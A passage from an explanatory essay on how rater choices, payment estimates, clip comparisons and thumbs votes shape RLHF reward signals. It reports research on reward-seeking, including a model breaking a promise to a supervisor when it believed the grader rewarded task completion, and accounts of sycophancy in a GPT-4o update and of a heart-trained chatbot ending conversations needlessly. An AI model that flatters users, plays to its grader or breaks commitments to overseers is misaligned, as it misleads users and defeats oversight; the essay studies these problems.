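| Corrected drug dose | 60% | 3 to 2 | 0.41 |

The reward gap for formatting is more than five times as large as the gap for correcting the dose. RLHF raises the average reward across prompts, so if the assistant could make only one of these improvements, training would favor the formatting. The wrong dose could put someone in hospital, but that risk affects the reward only if it changes how many raters pick the corrected answer.

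There is a reasonable argument for treating agreement among raters as a measure of benefit. Suppose each rater perceives how good an answer is with some random error, and picks whichever answer seems better. The more one answer benefits people than the other, the more raters will agree on it. Under a standard assumption about the distribution of the errors, their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and the reward gap equals the difference in benefit divided by the typical size of the error. Reward gaps would then be proportional to differences in benefit, provided that the errors were equally large for every comparison.

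Raters' errors are larger for the corrected dose than for the formatting, because anyone can see formatting and few people can check a dose. If the correction is worth 100 units and the typical error is 250, the reward gap is 100/250, or 0.4. If the formatting is worth 1 unit and the typical error is 0.45, the gap is 1/0.45, or about 2.2. The reward model receives only the raters' choices, so it can't distinguish a small benefit that everyone sees from a large one that most people miss.

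Expert raters would help with the dose, but their agreement would still be a poor guide to how much an improvement matters. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares correcting an obvious spelling mistake with replacing dangerous medical advice. If nearly everyone prefers the better answer in both cases, the two improvements get about the same reward gap. Whitfill and Slocum also note that most datasets contain only one comparison of any two responses, so the developer never observes P directly. The reward model has to estimate it from choices between other, similar responses.

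### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can solve this using only verdicts about which answer is better. Their proof considers two models that differ on just two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question, and model 2 writes the better birthday message. One developer cares more about the medical question, and another, who sells greeting cards, cares more about the message. Both agree on which answer to each prompt is better, so their comparison data are identical. Any such method must choose the same model for both developers, so one of them gets the wrong model.

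Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked people how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Five labelers did this for more than 25,000 pairs, and said it took roughly 6% to 10% longer than picking a winner. In one pair, the answers to a question about common data structures were a spreadsheet error message and a proper list, and the labeler valued the improvement at 6.34. In another, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" correctly but one was more formal, and the labeler valued the improvement at 0.13. Whitfill and Slocum adjusted for how widely each labeler's amounts varied, then trained models so that the difference in reward between the two answers matched the amount.

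The first test of the method used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that a labeler could say which model was better overall. Training on amounts favored the labeler's preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on amounts favored the preferred model 92% of the time, compared with 33% for training on choices.

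They then trained a small language model, Mistral-7B, on the real data using both methods. The comparison method was direct preference optimization, which trains the model on people's choices without a separate reward model.

| Test | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favors the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by what labelers would pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
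| Same, where answers differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, where answers differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The model trained on amounts did not favor the preferred response noticeably more often, but it did better on the comparisons that labelers considered important and worse on style. Whitfill and Slocum predicted this change. The overall results are close to the 50% expected from guessing, and both models scored below 50% on substance, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the model's priorities changed than that the assistant improved.

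Willingness to pay is a traditional measure of decision utility, and it shows how strong a preference is, which a simple choice does not. But the money was hypothetical, and the labelers were not going to use the answers. A labeler who doesn't notice the wrong dose won't offer anything to correct it. The method helps when labelers can see that an improvement matters, but not when they misjudge what it would do for the user.

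### Seeing both answers at once

Seeing two options side by side helps people notice when one is simply worse, as in the pain episodes described earlier. Christopher Hsee, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, found another example in 1998 with two sets of dinnerware. One had 24 intact pieces. The other had the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw only one set judged the smaller one more favorably, because the broken pieces spoiled the larger one. People who saw both preferred the larger set.

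The disadvantage is that comparison makes small differences look important. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, asked 249 students to imagine they had published a book of their poems. Some students saw four possible sales figures together and predicted how happy they would be with each, on a scale from 1 to 9. Others saw only one figure.

| Copies sold | Happiness, all four figures in view | Happiness, one figure in view |
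|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Going from 80 copies to 240 added more than five points of happiness for students who saw all the figures, but less than one point for those who saw a single figure. Hsee and Zhang explain that people who see a single value can usually tell whether it is good or bad, but not how good. They therefore notice the difference between selling nothing and selling something, but hardly notice differences in degree. People who compare several values exaggerate the differences in degree, which is called the distinction bias. The bias disappeared when Hsee and Zhang replaced sales with a professor's grades, which students know how to judge without a comparison.

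Another of their experiments is closer to the rater's position, because some participants chose for other people. Students in China could either write about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate, or write about a success while eating a 5-gram one. Hsee and Zhang asked some of them to choose the option that would make other students happiest, and told them that those students would never know about the alternative. Of these choosers, 65% picked the failure and the large chocolate. Among students who knew of only one option, those who wrote about a failure rated their experience −0.71 on a scale from −4 to +4, while those who wrote about a success rated theirs 2.41. The choosers had correctly predicted that a success would be more pleasant to recall, but they also expected the larger chocolate to give much more pleasure than the small one, and it gave no more.

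The evidence for the bias is mixed. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated two of the experiments with 824 people. They reproduced the poetry result but not the other, in which people compared lists of 10 and 25 pleasant or unpleasant words and overestimated how much the length would affect their mood. The poetry experiment involves only imagined happiness, so replicating it doesn't show that people mispredict real experiences. The chocolate experiment does involve real experiences, but they did not repeat it.

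If the bias affects raters, it matters most when an answer has a small advantage of one kind and a serious disadvantage of another. A rater who chooses eight tips over an equally good list of five does the user little harm, but choosing them over five tips that suit the user's situation is more like choosing the large chocolate. Comparison could also widen the reward gap for formatting in the earlier example, because many raters will agree on a difference that is obvious side by side, even if a user who received either answer alone would barely notice it.

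Showing each answer to a different rater would avoid this, but would bring back the mistake with the broken dinnerware. Side-by-side comparison is therefore better for finding errors and omissions that raters can recognize than for deciding how long, warm or polished an answer should be.

### AI judges and models that side with the grader

Many comparisons no longer involve a person. Wang and colleagues describe two earlier datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar, whose developers had GPT-4 choose between responses. GPT-4 was less accurate than the best reward models trained on human judgments, and it tended to choose its own responses. The alternative is to train a judge on human choices, as NVIDIA does with HelpSteer3. Wang and colleagues' best reward models picked the better response 82.4% of the time on one standard test and 73.7% on another.

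A judge of this kind predicts what a rater would pick. If the rater was guessing what would help the user, the judge's score is a prediction of that guess. The judge can also reproduce any distinction bias in the ratings, or any confusion about what "helpful" means. Developers can apply it to millions of responses that no person has read.

An assistant trained on such scores could learn to help the user, or it could learn to produce whatever it expects the judge to reward. As long as the judge rewards helpful answers, both behave the same way. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to tell them apart by giving models false information about what the grader rewards. They use "grader" for whatever scores a model's output.

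The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy's documents described an automated grader that rewards the model for writing code in one harmless style, such as double quotation marks, and users who prefer another, such as single ones. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. If each copy mostly writes in the style its own documents attribute to the grader, the model is following the grader's preference rather than users'. The documents gave the grader and users opposite preferences because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too.

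Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided with the grader more strongly, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. This shift toward the grader was clear on short programming problems, but the results were mixed on some longer tasks. When the documents set users, leadership and the law against one another, the results changed much less during training.

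The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, also reports a test of honesty in which the grader's preference conflicts with that of OpenAI's leadership. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. A late version of the model broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, and 9% of the time when the two preferences were swapped. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

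The results do not show that RLHF has the same effect, because the grader in these documents was an automated code checker, not a judge trained to imitate human raters. Højmark and colleagues tested coding partly because they expected the tendency to be strongest where developers apply the most reinforcement learning. They suggest that a chat model trained with RLHF may instead be most sensitive to what earns reward in conversation. Such a model would give the answer it predicts a rater will pick, even when it has information that a different answer would be better for the user.

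## A rater watches two clips of behaviour and picks one

Researchers who train robots and game-playing programs often show people two short recordings of behavior and ask which they prefer. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularized this method in 2017, and developers later adapted it to language models. Unlike a chatbot's answer, which is on the screen all at once, a robot's behavior takes time, and some moments go better than others. The rater has to turn two series of moments into one choice, which makes this the rating task closest to the cold-water experiment. Researchers have also written equations for competing accounts of how people make that choice and tested them on people.

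### Adding up the reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent (the robot or program) moves through a series of situations, called states. At each step it takes an action and receives a reward, a number for how good the step was, and it tries to collect as much reward as possible over the whole task. Developers who want to learn the reward from people's choices usually assume that a rater adds it up over each clip and tends to prefer the larger sum. This is the *partial-return model*, "partial" because a clip shows only part of the task:

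P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(SA − SB)))

Here SA and SB are the sums of the rewards in clips A and B, so this is the Bradley-Terry formula with a sum in place of a single score. The developer doesn't know the rewards, so an algorithm adjusts the reward for each kind of step until the sums predict the raters' choices as well as possible. This is still current practice. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds labels from raters giving the reasons for their choices, but it still scores a clip by combining the predicted rewards of its steps.

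The sum of rewards has the same form as total utility, but it doesn't add up instant utility. The reward for a step is just the number that best fits the raters' choices, and a rater who watches a robot arm drop a cup may feel very little.

### Judging the decisions

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, objected that summing a clip's rewards leaves out where the clip starts and ends. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for every step and gains 10 when it reaches a goal. In clip A it walks from 8 steps away from the goal to 5, and in clip B from 5 to 8. Both clips have a return of −3, so the partial-return model predicts that raters will choose each one half the time. Most people would pick clip A, in which the agent gets closer to the goal.

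Knox and colleagues proposed that raters judge how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones available. They call this shortfall *regret*, though nobody has to feel any. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

regret = V(start) − (S + V(end))

where S is the sum of rewards in the clip and V is the most reward that the agent could still collect from a given state. From 8 steps away, for example, V is 10 − 8 = 2.

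| | Clip A (8 steps away to 5) | Clip B (5 steps away to 8) |
|---|---|---|
| V at the start | 2 | 5 |
| Reward during the clip | −3 | −3 |
| V at the end | 5 | 2 |
| Regret | 2 − (−3 + 5) = 0 | 5 − (−3 + 2) = 6 |

Each step in the wrong direction wastes 2 points, one for the step itself and one for the step back. The regret model puts these numbers into the same kind of formula, with the signs reversed because less regret is better:

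P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regretB − regretA)))

This gives a probability of 99.8% that the rater picks clip A.

When chance affects the results, the model adds up a shortfall for each decision:

regret = Σ [V(s) − Q(s, a)]

Q(s, a) is the reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and makes the best decisions afterward. By this measure, buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision even if the ticket wins. The partial-return model, however, predicts that a rater will probably prefer the clip with the win.

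In Kahneman's terms, a rater who follows the regret model makes a forecast, V(end), of what will happen after the clip ends and judges the agent's skill by comparing its behaviour with the best available decision. This requires the rater to recognize good decisions, and Knox and colleagues accept that people will do so less reliably in areas they know little about. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model that requires less knowledge, because the rater has to work out how the agent in the clip would probably continue, but not what a perfect agent would do.

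The two accounts make the same predictions when both clips start in the same state, end in the same state, and involve no randomness, because V(start) and V(end) then cancel out. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates comparisons of complete runs for this reason. Comparing complete runs makes it harder to tell which steps in a long run led to the preference.

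### Which model fits people's choices

Knox and colleagues tested both models with a delivery game in which a van moves around a grid of 100 squares. Most moves cost $1 or $2, reaching the destination earns $50, and hitting a sheep loses $50. People recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk learned the rules by playing, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing participants who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

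Knox and colleagues measured fit with the same penalty that developers use to train reward models. The penalty averaged 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. At those values, the regret model typically gave the clip that people chose a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing. Regret fits better, but it leaves most of the variation in people's choices unexplained. The game may have put the regret model at a disadvantage, because they designed it so that bad moves, but not the best ones, were easy to spot.

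A second analysis supports their main objection more directly. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to choose the clip in which the van's position improved more (correlation of at least .3). So where the van starts and ends affects people's choices separately from the reward collected in between.

Knox and colleagues also used the choices to train agents. With about 180 choices or more, both models always produced an agent that played almost perfectly. With fewer, the regret model succeeded more often. The comparison favours partial return, because the researchers had collected some of the clips specifically to help that model. Without those clips, the partial return model's agents did worse than one that moved at random.

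Participants knew what every event in the game was worth, so the experiment shows how people combine known values into a choice, but not how they would combine feelings, which have no stated values.

### When the algorithm assumes the wrong model

If raters judge by regret but the algorithm is designed as if they add up reward, it learns how much worse each action is than the best one available and wrongly uses that as the reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) worked this out in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*.

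In the walking example, the true reward is −1 for every step and 10 for reaching the goal. Raters who judge by regret would teach the algorithm that a step toward the goal is worth 0 and a step away is worth −2. This does little harm if these values are exact. An agent that maximizes them still walks straight to the goal, and it learns faster than it would from the true reward because the penalty for a mistake comes immediately.

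But the choices don't determine the numbers exactly. For example, adding 1.5 to the value of every step doesn't change any prediction about clips of equal length. A step toward the goal is then worth 1.5 and a step away −0.5, so walking one step away and one step back earns 1 point. An agent that maximizes its total reward would repeat this loop forever and never reach the goal. If the values are too low instead, an agent may rush to end a task it should have continued. In tests on small grid tasks with simulated raters, Knox and colleagues found that the total reward for the highest-reward loop was a good predictor of when the mistaken interpretation would hurt performance.

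Even if raters do add up reward, their choices between clips of equal length leave the constant undetermined. A reward model for chatbot answers has no natural zero either, but that matters less when the assistant only chooses between answers to the same prompt. For an agent that decides when to stop, the zero determines whether another minute of activity is worth having. Total utility depends on the zero for the same reason.

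One remedy is to include clips in which the task finishes early and the remaining steps earn exactly zero. In the simulations this improved performance greatly, though it didn't remove the bias completely. Another remedy is to accept that the numbers measure the quality of decisions and have the agent take the highest-scoring action in each state. Adding a constant to every action's score then doesn't change which action the agent takes.

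### Teaching raters to follow a model

Developers can also leave the algorithm as it is and change how raters choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways of doing this with the delivery game. They showed some participants each clip's partial return or regret beside the clip, without telling them to use the number. They taught others to calculate one of the two and choose by it, with practice and feedback. For a third group, they changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" They asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" to encourage choices based on partial return, and which reflected "better decision-making" to encourage choices based on regret.

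The table gives the percentage of choices that matched the intended model, for participants the researchers tried to influence and for a control group.

| Change | Intended model | Control group | Influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number displayed | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Number displayed | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
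| Training, then a different game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a different game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| New question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| New question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displaying the numbers had a large effect, but it is only a proof of concept, because a developer who could calculate them would already know the reward and not need raters. Training is more practical, and it worked for both models within the same game. When participants moved on to a new game about a spaceship, only the training in partial return carried over. Those taught regret reported more difficulty concentrating, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the calculation tired them out. There was also less room for improvement, because the control group's choices already matched the regret model 73% of the time.

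Changing the question raised agreement only with the partial return model. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, asking about decision-making lowered agreement with the regret model from 65.9% to 61.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. The groups in these tests had nine or ten people each, compared with about 40 in the tests that displayed numbers. The researchers also excluded 33 of the 60 people in the first test of the questions, mostly for failing to understand the game, so a developer with less attentive raters might see different effects.

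Getting raters to follow a model does not guarantee a better agent. Participants trained in partial return followed it more consistently in their choices, but the algorithm learned worse rewards from those choices than from the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the missing zero. Participants also said they agreed with partial return less often than with regret when they had been taught it, with average ratings of 4.2 and 6.3 on a scale from 1 to 7.

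The experiment does show that people can learn to add up the values in a clip when they would otherwise judge it differently. To make ratings reflect total utility, one could therefore try asking raters for a total. This would be harder outside a game because raters would have no agreed values to add.

### A judge who follows the peak-end rule

Neither model gives extra weight to the most intense moment or the last one. For example, one clip might contain two steps with rewards of −3 each, and a longer clip might contain the same two steps followed by a third with a reward of −1.

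| | −3, −3 | −3, −3, −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | −6 | −7 |
| Average of worst and last step | −3 | −2 |

A rater who adds up the rewards prefers the shorter clip, while a rater who follows the peak-end rule prefers the longer one, just as most students chose the longer cold-water trial. If raters keep choosing the longer clip, an algorithm based on partial return can fit their choices only by giving the last step a reward above zero. The agent would then learn to end a bad run with an extra, slightly bad step.

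A preference for the longer clip wouldn't prove that raters follow the peak-end rule, though. If both clips start in the same state, the regret model also predicts that preference whenever the extra step improves the agent's prospects by more than 1 point. A better test would use clips of equal length that start and end in the same states, so that partial return and regret rank them the same way. One clip might have rewards of −3, −1 and −3, and the other −3, −3 and −2. The first has a better sum (−7 against −8) but a worse peak-end average (−3 against −2.5). If raters chose the second, an algorithm that assumed partial return would assign the −2 step a higher reward than the −1 step.

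Nobody appears to have tested a peak-end model on people's choices between clips of this kind. Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, recognized that the peak-end rule could undermine their assumption that every moment counts equally. They played the clips side by side in a loop to reduce the problem, but didn't measure whether it existed. *Preference Transformer* (2023) cites Kahneman on people's sensitivity to remarkable moments, and replaces the plain sum with a weighted one whose weights are learned by a neural network. The network could learn to emphasize peaks and endings if raters do, but this wouldn't by itself test the peak-end rule against other rules.

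The rule has also inspired a model of when people interrupt a robot. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections from 120 people. One of their hypotheses is that the robot's behavior seems to improve up to some point and then worsen until the person steps in. This hypothesis is about the timing of an interruption, so we can infer little from it about how someone would compare two finished recordings.

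The earlier experiments suggest opposite predictions. Looping the clips side by side should help raters notice when the longer one is worse, as side-by-side presentation helped people judging profiles of painful episodes. But people who read another person's discomfort ratings one series at a time followed the peak-end rule closely, and raters may judge each clip that way before comparing the two. The delivery-game data could not easily show which prediction is right, because most of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' clips are three moves long, so the worst move and the last one usually make up most of the clip.

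### Why the difference disappears for single chatbot answers

When a rater compares two chatbot answers, each "clip" has only one step, with the prompt as the state and the answer as the action. Under the partial-return model, the sum is a single reward for the answer. Under the regret model, each answer's regret is V(prompt) − Q(prompt, answer). Both answers respond to the same prompt, so V(prompt) cancels out, leaving only the difference between the two Q values. In either case the developer fits one number per answer, using the same formula and the same choices, and trains the assistant to give answers with high numbers. Knox and colleagues showed in 2024 that the two models lead to the same algorithm.

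The number still means different things under the two models. Suppose someone asks about a tax deadline and the assistant replies by asking which country they live in. That reply provides no information, but it makes a correct answer possible on the next turn. If the number is a reward for the reply alone, standard training gives no weight to later turns, which Knox and colleagues consider hard to justify for an assistant that holds conversations. If the number reflects regret, the rater has already taken the rest of the conversation into account. The second interpretation is more coherent, but we can't establish from the raters' choices that they judge replies this way. The two models would make different predictions again if raters compared several turns at a time, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues said in April 2026 was not yet common in training.

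A language model's reasoning also has many steps, and Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, apply the regret model to them. They argue that people judge an unfinished piece of reasoning by imagining where it will lead and what the writer could have done instead. Their method, RePO, calculates the regret of a step as

regret = α × (D − ln(p / p₀))

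where p is the probability that the ideal assistant would write this step, p₀ is the probability under the model before training, and α is a constant. D measures how far the model that wrote the text departs from the ideal one in the steps that follow. In training, the assistant being trained takes the place of the ideal one. Direct preference optimization, the method that trains on choices without a separate reward model, uses only the ratio p / p₀. RePO therefore adds a penalty for what comes later.

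In June 2026 Kim and colleagues reported that RePO worked better than direct preference optimization on most of their tests. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares answers, their smaller model won 36.6% of comparisons with RePO and 23.9% with direct preference optimization, after adjustment for length. KTO, a method that borrows from Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory the idea that losses weigh more than gains, was close behind RePO at 34.7%. On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, KTO beat RePO by 30.4% to 27.1%.

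Kim and colleagues also cut the endings off correct math solutions and labeled the shortened versions as worse. With direct preference optimization, adding 30,000 pairs of full and shortened solutions to the training data raised the smaller model's score on a set of school math problems from 72.6% to 77.7%. With RePO, the score stayed at about 80%, which suggests that RePO already favors reasoning that reaches an answer.

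These results support RePO as a training method, but not its account of human judgment. The training pairs for chat were synthetic, and in mathematics the preferred solution was the correct one. The experiments include no human choices that could show whether people were imagining the future, comparing alternatives or doing something else. The best evidence on that question is still the 1,812 choices about a delivery van.

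## Users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down during a conversation

Many chatbots put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. Unlike a paid rater, a user who presses one had their own reason for asking the question and may be about to act on the answer. The user also votes soon after reading, so the vote looks like a report of instant utility.

### What a vote records

Researchers who measure instant utility choose when to ask for a rating, whereas users choose when to press a thumb and usually don't press one at all. In the spring-break study, the handheld computer beeped whether or not anything interesting was happening. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports on a similar signal at Meta, where users can hold a finger on a reply to attach a heart, and about one message in a thousand gets one. The other 999 may have been dull, annoying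 or so useful that the user went straight back to work. Calculating total utility requires a value for every moment, so it can't be done from votes like these.

People also react at unusual moments. Han and colleagues found that hearts cluster in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which people bond with the chatbot, and that people often use one to end a conversation warmly. A heart on a goodbye message probably expresses thanks for the whole conversation, so it is closer to remembered utility than to the pleasure of reading that message.

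Other votes may have little to do with feelings. Han and colleagues also found hearts on factual answers that users apparently thought were correct, which suggests those users were judging quality. Someone who asks for help with a message to an estranged brother may approve the draft because they expect it to work, so their vote reflects predicted utility. Another may press thumbs-up because the assistant agreed that the brother was to blame. On Claude.ai, either button sends the conversation to Anthropic, so users can also press thumbs-down to report a fault.

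### What happened when Meta trained on hearts

Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a user would add a heart to a reply. The label was 1 if the user had added a heart and 0 if not, so a reply that a user liked but didn't react to got the same label as one they disliked. The model's score therefore depends on how much people like a reply and on how likely they are to react when they like it.

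Suppose that 90% of users are satisfied with a corrected spreadsheet formula, and one in 2,000 of those satisfied users adds a heart. Suppose also that 60% are satisfied with a warm goodbye, and one in 300 of those adds a heart. The formula then gets a heart from 0.045% of users and the goodbye from 0.2%, so the goodbye scores more than four times as high although fewer users are satisfied with it. Measuring the share of votes that are thumbs-up avoids treating silence as disapproval, but it describes only the people who vote.

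Meta combined the heart score with separate scores for helpfulness and safety, and trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to the heart score. It then randomly assigned users to the versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts received | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
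| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The version with the highest weight gained about 280 hearts per million messages, with the largest increases in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Its average helpfulness score fell by 16%. Its replies became more cheerful, but it also began to end conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye, and it did so again after each further message.

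In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. If users meant those hearts as thanks for the earlier conversation, the reward model wrongly attributed them to the farewell, even though its input included up to ten earlier turns. Han and colleagues also report that the model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones and sometimes penalized appropriate refusals.

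Because Meta assigned users at random, the experiment is strong evidence that training on hearts produces more hearts, but much weaker evidence that users were better off. Han and colleagues describe hearts as a proxy for satisfaction and don't claim to measure it directly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had already run into a similar problem with GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model in early 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained and tested the update it released that April. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI already combined several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness and safety, and their relative weights shaped the result.

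Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used ChatGPT. The results were favorable, and so were most of the company's other tests. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, four of whom said that users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it each day.

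Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought HH felt slightly off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in extravagant language. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of an assistant to please people rather than give accurate answers or good advice. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh the testers' impressions against measurements from users, and it chose to launch.

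The update reached all users on Friday, April 25. Many soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. More seriously, OpenAI found that the model was reinforcing people's anger and doubts and urging them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday the company changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

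OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In its longer account of May 2, it added that votes can favor agreeable answers and that the combined changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not say how much each change contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams at OpenAI blamed training that gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked. The votes were therefore probably an important cause, but neither account compares HH with an otherwise identical model trained without the votes.

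"Short-term" could refer to two different problems. The first is that a person who votes immediately doesn't yet know what will happen if they open the café. The second is that they are judging only one answer, and a compliment that pleases them once may annoy them the twentieth time.

The backlash doesn't show that most users came to dislike HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the complaints to OpenAI's most vocal users, who may differ from the people who press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering.

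### Return visits are choices

Unlike thumbs, return visits are choices, so they record decision utility, the weight someone gives to using ChatGPT compared with other ways of spending their time. They also come later than a thumb, when the person remembers earlier conversations and may have experienced the results. In the spring-break study, remembered experience best predicted whether students wanted to repeat the trip.

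Return visits did not correct for votes cast too early in April 2025, when HH did better on daily returns as well. People may come back because the advice worked, because they enjoyed the flattery, out of habit, or because they have grown attached over weeks. Someone whose problem was completely solved may have no reason to return.

Meta's data also show only a weak link between votes and visits. Han and colleagues compared new users' first-day reactions with whether they were still active in the second week. When the share of hearts was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. From a baseline probability of 50%, that is an increase to about 52%. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. The analysis adjusted for first-day activity, but people who already liked chatbots could still have been more likely both to add hearts and to stay.

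The *Wall Street Journal*, in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, reported that ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and that OpenAI used their choices to train GPT-4o. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization". Early versions that relied heavily on these choices did not improve much on internal tests of science and reasoning. The users have a real need, but they still choose before they have used either answer.

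In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, and hopes they will subscribe for a long time. It said it had changed how it used feedback after the April update, and was working on measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment".

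These aims involve different kinds of evidence. Whether someone achieved what they came for is a judgment about a goal, while returning and subscribing are choices. Long-term usefulness depends on consequences that may appear after the user has closed the app. OpenAI did not explain how it would measure these aims or what it would do if the measures conflicted.

Making the model safer could already conflict with increasing daily use that autumn. Some users had complained that GPT-5, which was less validating than GPT-4o, was cold. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This goal shows that daily use still mattered when OpenAI judged its product, but not that OpenAI trained its models to bring people back,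 because a business goal is not a reward signal.

A small group kept choosing GPT-4o for much longer. When OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on February 13, 2026, about 0.1% of ChatGPT users were still using it every day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could be 100,000 people, some of whom protested that the newer model was cold. Because their preference lasted for months, it is strong evidence of decision utility rather than a momentary reaction to a compliment, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4o was good for these users.

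### Approval in conversations that could mislead the user

Sharma and colleagues studied which kinds of conversation get thumbs-up from users of Anthropic's assistant, Claude. They focused on *disempowerment potential*, a conversation's potential to lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. For example, an assistant might agree that a user's neighbors are spying on them, call their partner toxic, or write a breakup message for them to send unchanged.

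Their main sample contained 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. They removed purely technical conversations and others with little relevance, then had a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, grade the rest from "none" to "severe" on each type of distortion. Anthropic puts the severe cases at roughly 1 conversation in 1,300 for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

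The approval rates come from a different dataset. Between October 2024 and November 2025, Sharma and colleagues sampled 563,612 conversations in which a user had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These users chose to give feedback, so they may not represent everyone who uses Claude. The researchers graded these conversations in the same way and compared each group's approval rate with the overall rate, which was 79.8% thumbs-up.

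| What the conversation could distort | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that the distortion had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above the overall rate | Above the overall rate |
| Value judgments | Above the overall rate | Well below |
| Actions | Above the overall rate | Well below |

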